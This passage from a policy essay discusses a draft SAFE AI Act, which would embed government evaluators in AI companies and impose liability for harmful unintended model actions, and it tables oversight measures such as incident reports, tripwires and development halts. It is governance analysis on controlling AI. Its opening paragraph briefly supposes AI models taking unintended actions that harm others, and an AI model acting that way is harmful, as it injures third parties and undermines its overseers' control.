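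The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, depends least on a model being released. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could watch unreleased models. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, so a court could consider the harm without first deciding whether the AI system was in charge. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which might give a proposal like OpenAI's the enforcement it lacks.

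However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. At METR's current rate, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before July 2028. A government needs time to hire evaluators and write rules, but companies could start reporting incidents and keeping decision records within weeks. Congress could reduce the danger from the delay by making those duties take effect at once.

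### Comparing the measures

The table gives rough judgements of the downside of adopting each measure too early, how easily people can undo it, and whether it needs a clear trigger. For measures that need one, an arbitrary threshold is more useful than a perfect one nobody can identify, provided outsiders can check whether it has been crossed.

| Measure | Cost if early | Ease of reversal | Need for a clear trigger |
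|---|---|---|---|
| Decision records | A few hours a month | Very easy | None |
| Named responsible person | Low, unless the liability is heavy | Easy | None |
| Incident reports | Some unnecessary paperwork | Easy | A rough definition of an incident |
| Rehearsed return of work | A few weeks of managers' time a year | Easy to stop, but the skills then fade | None |
| Checks that increase with permissions | Low at first, rising with the permissions | Fairly easy | No single line |
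| Tripwire that freezes new permissions | Delayed benefits from the AI system | Too easy if the firm can waive it alone | Yes, but the firm can choose it |
| Government approval before release | Delays to useful models | Hard once it is law | A definition of an advanced model |
| Shared limit on perplexity | Slower progress for every company that joins | Fairly easy if all agree to raise it | An exact number and someone to check it |
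| Halt to further development | Very high | Easy to end, but the lost time is gone | Yes, and rivals must accept it too |
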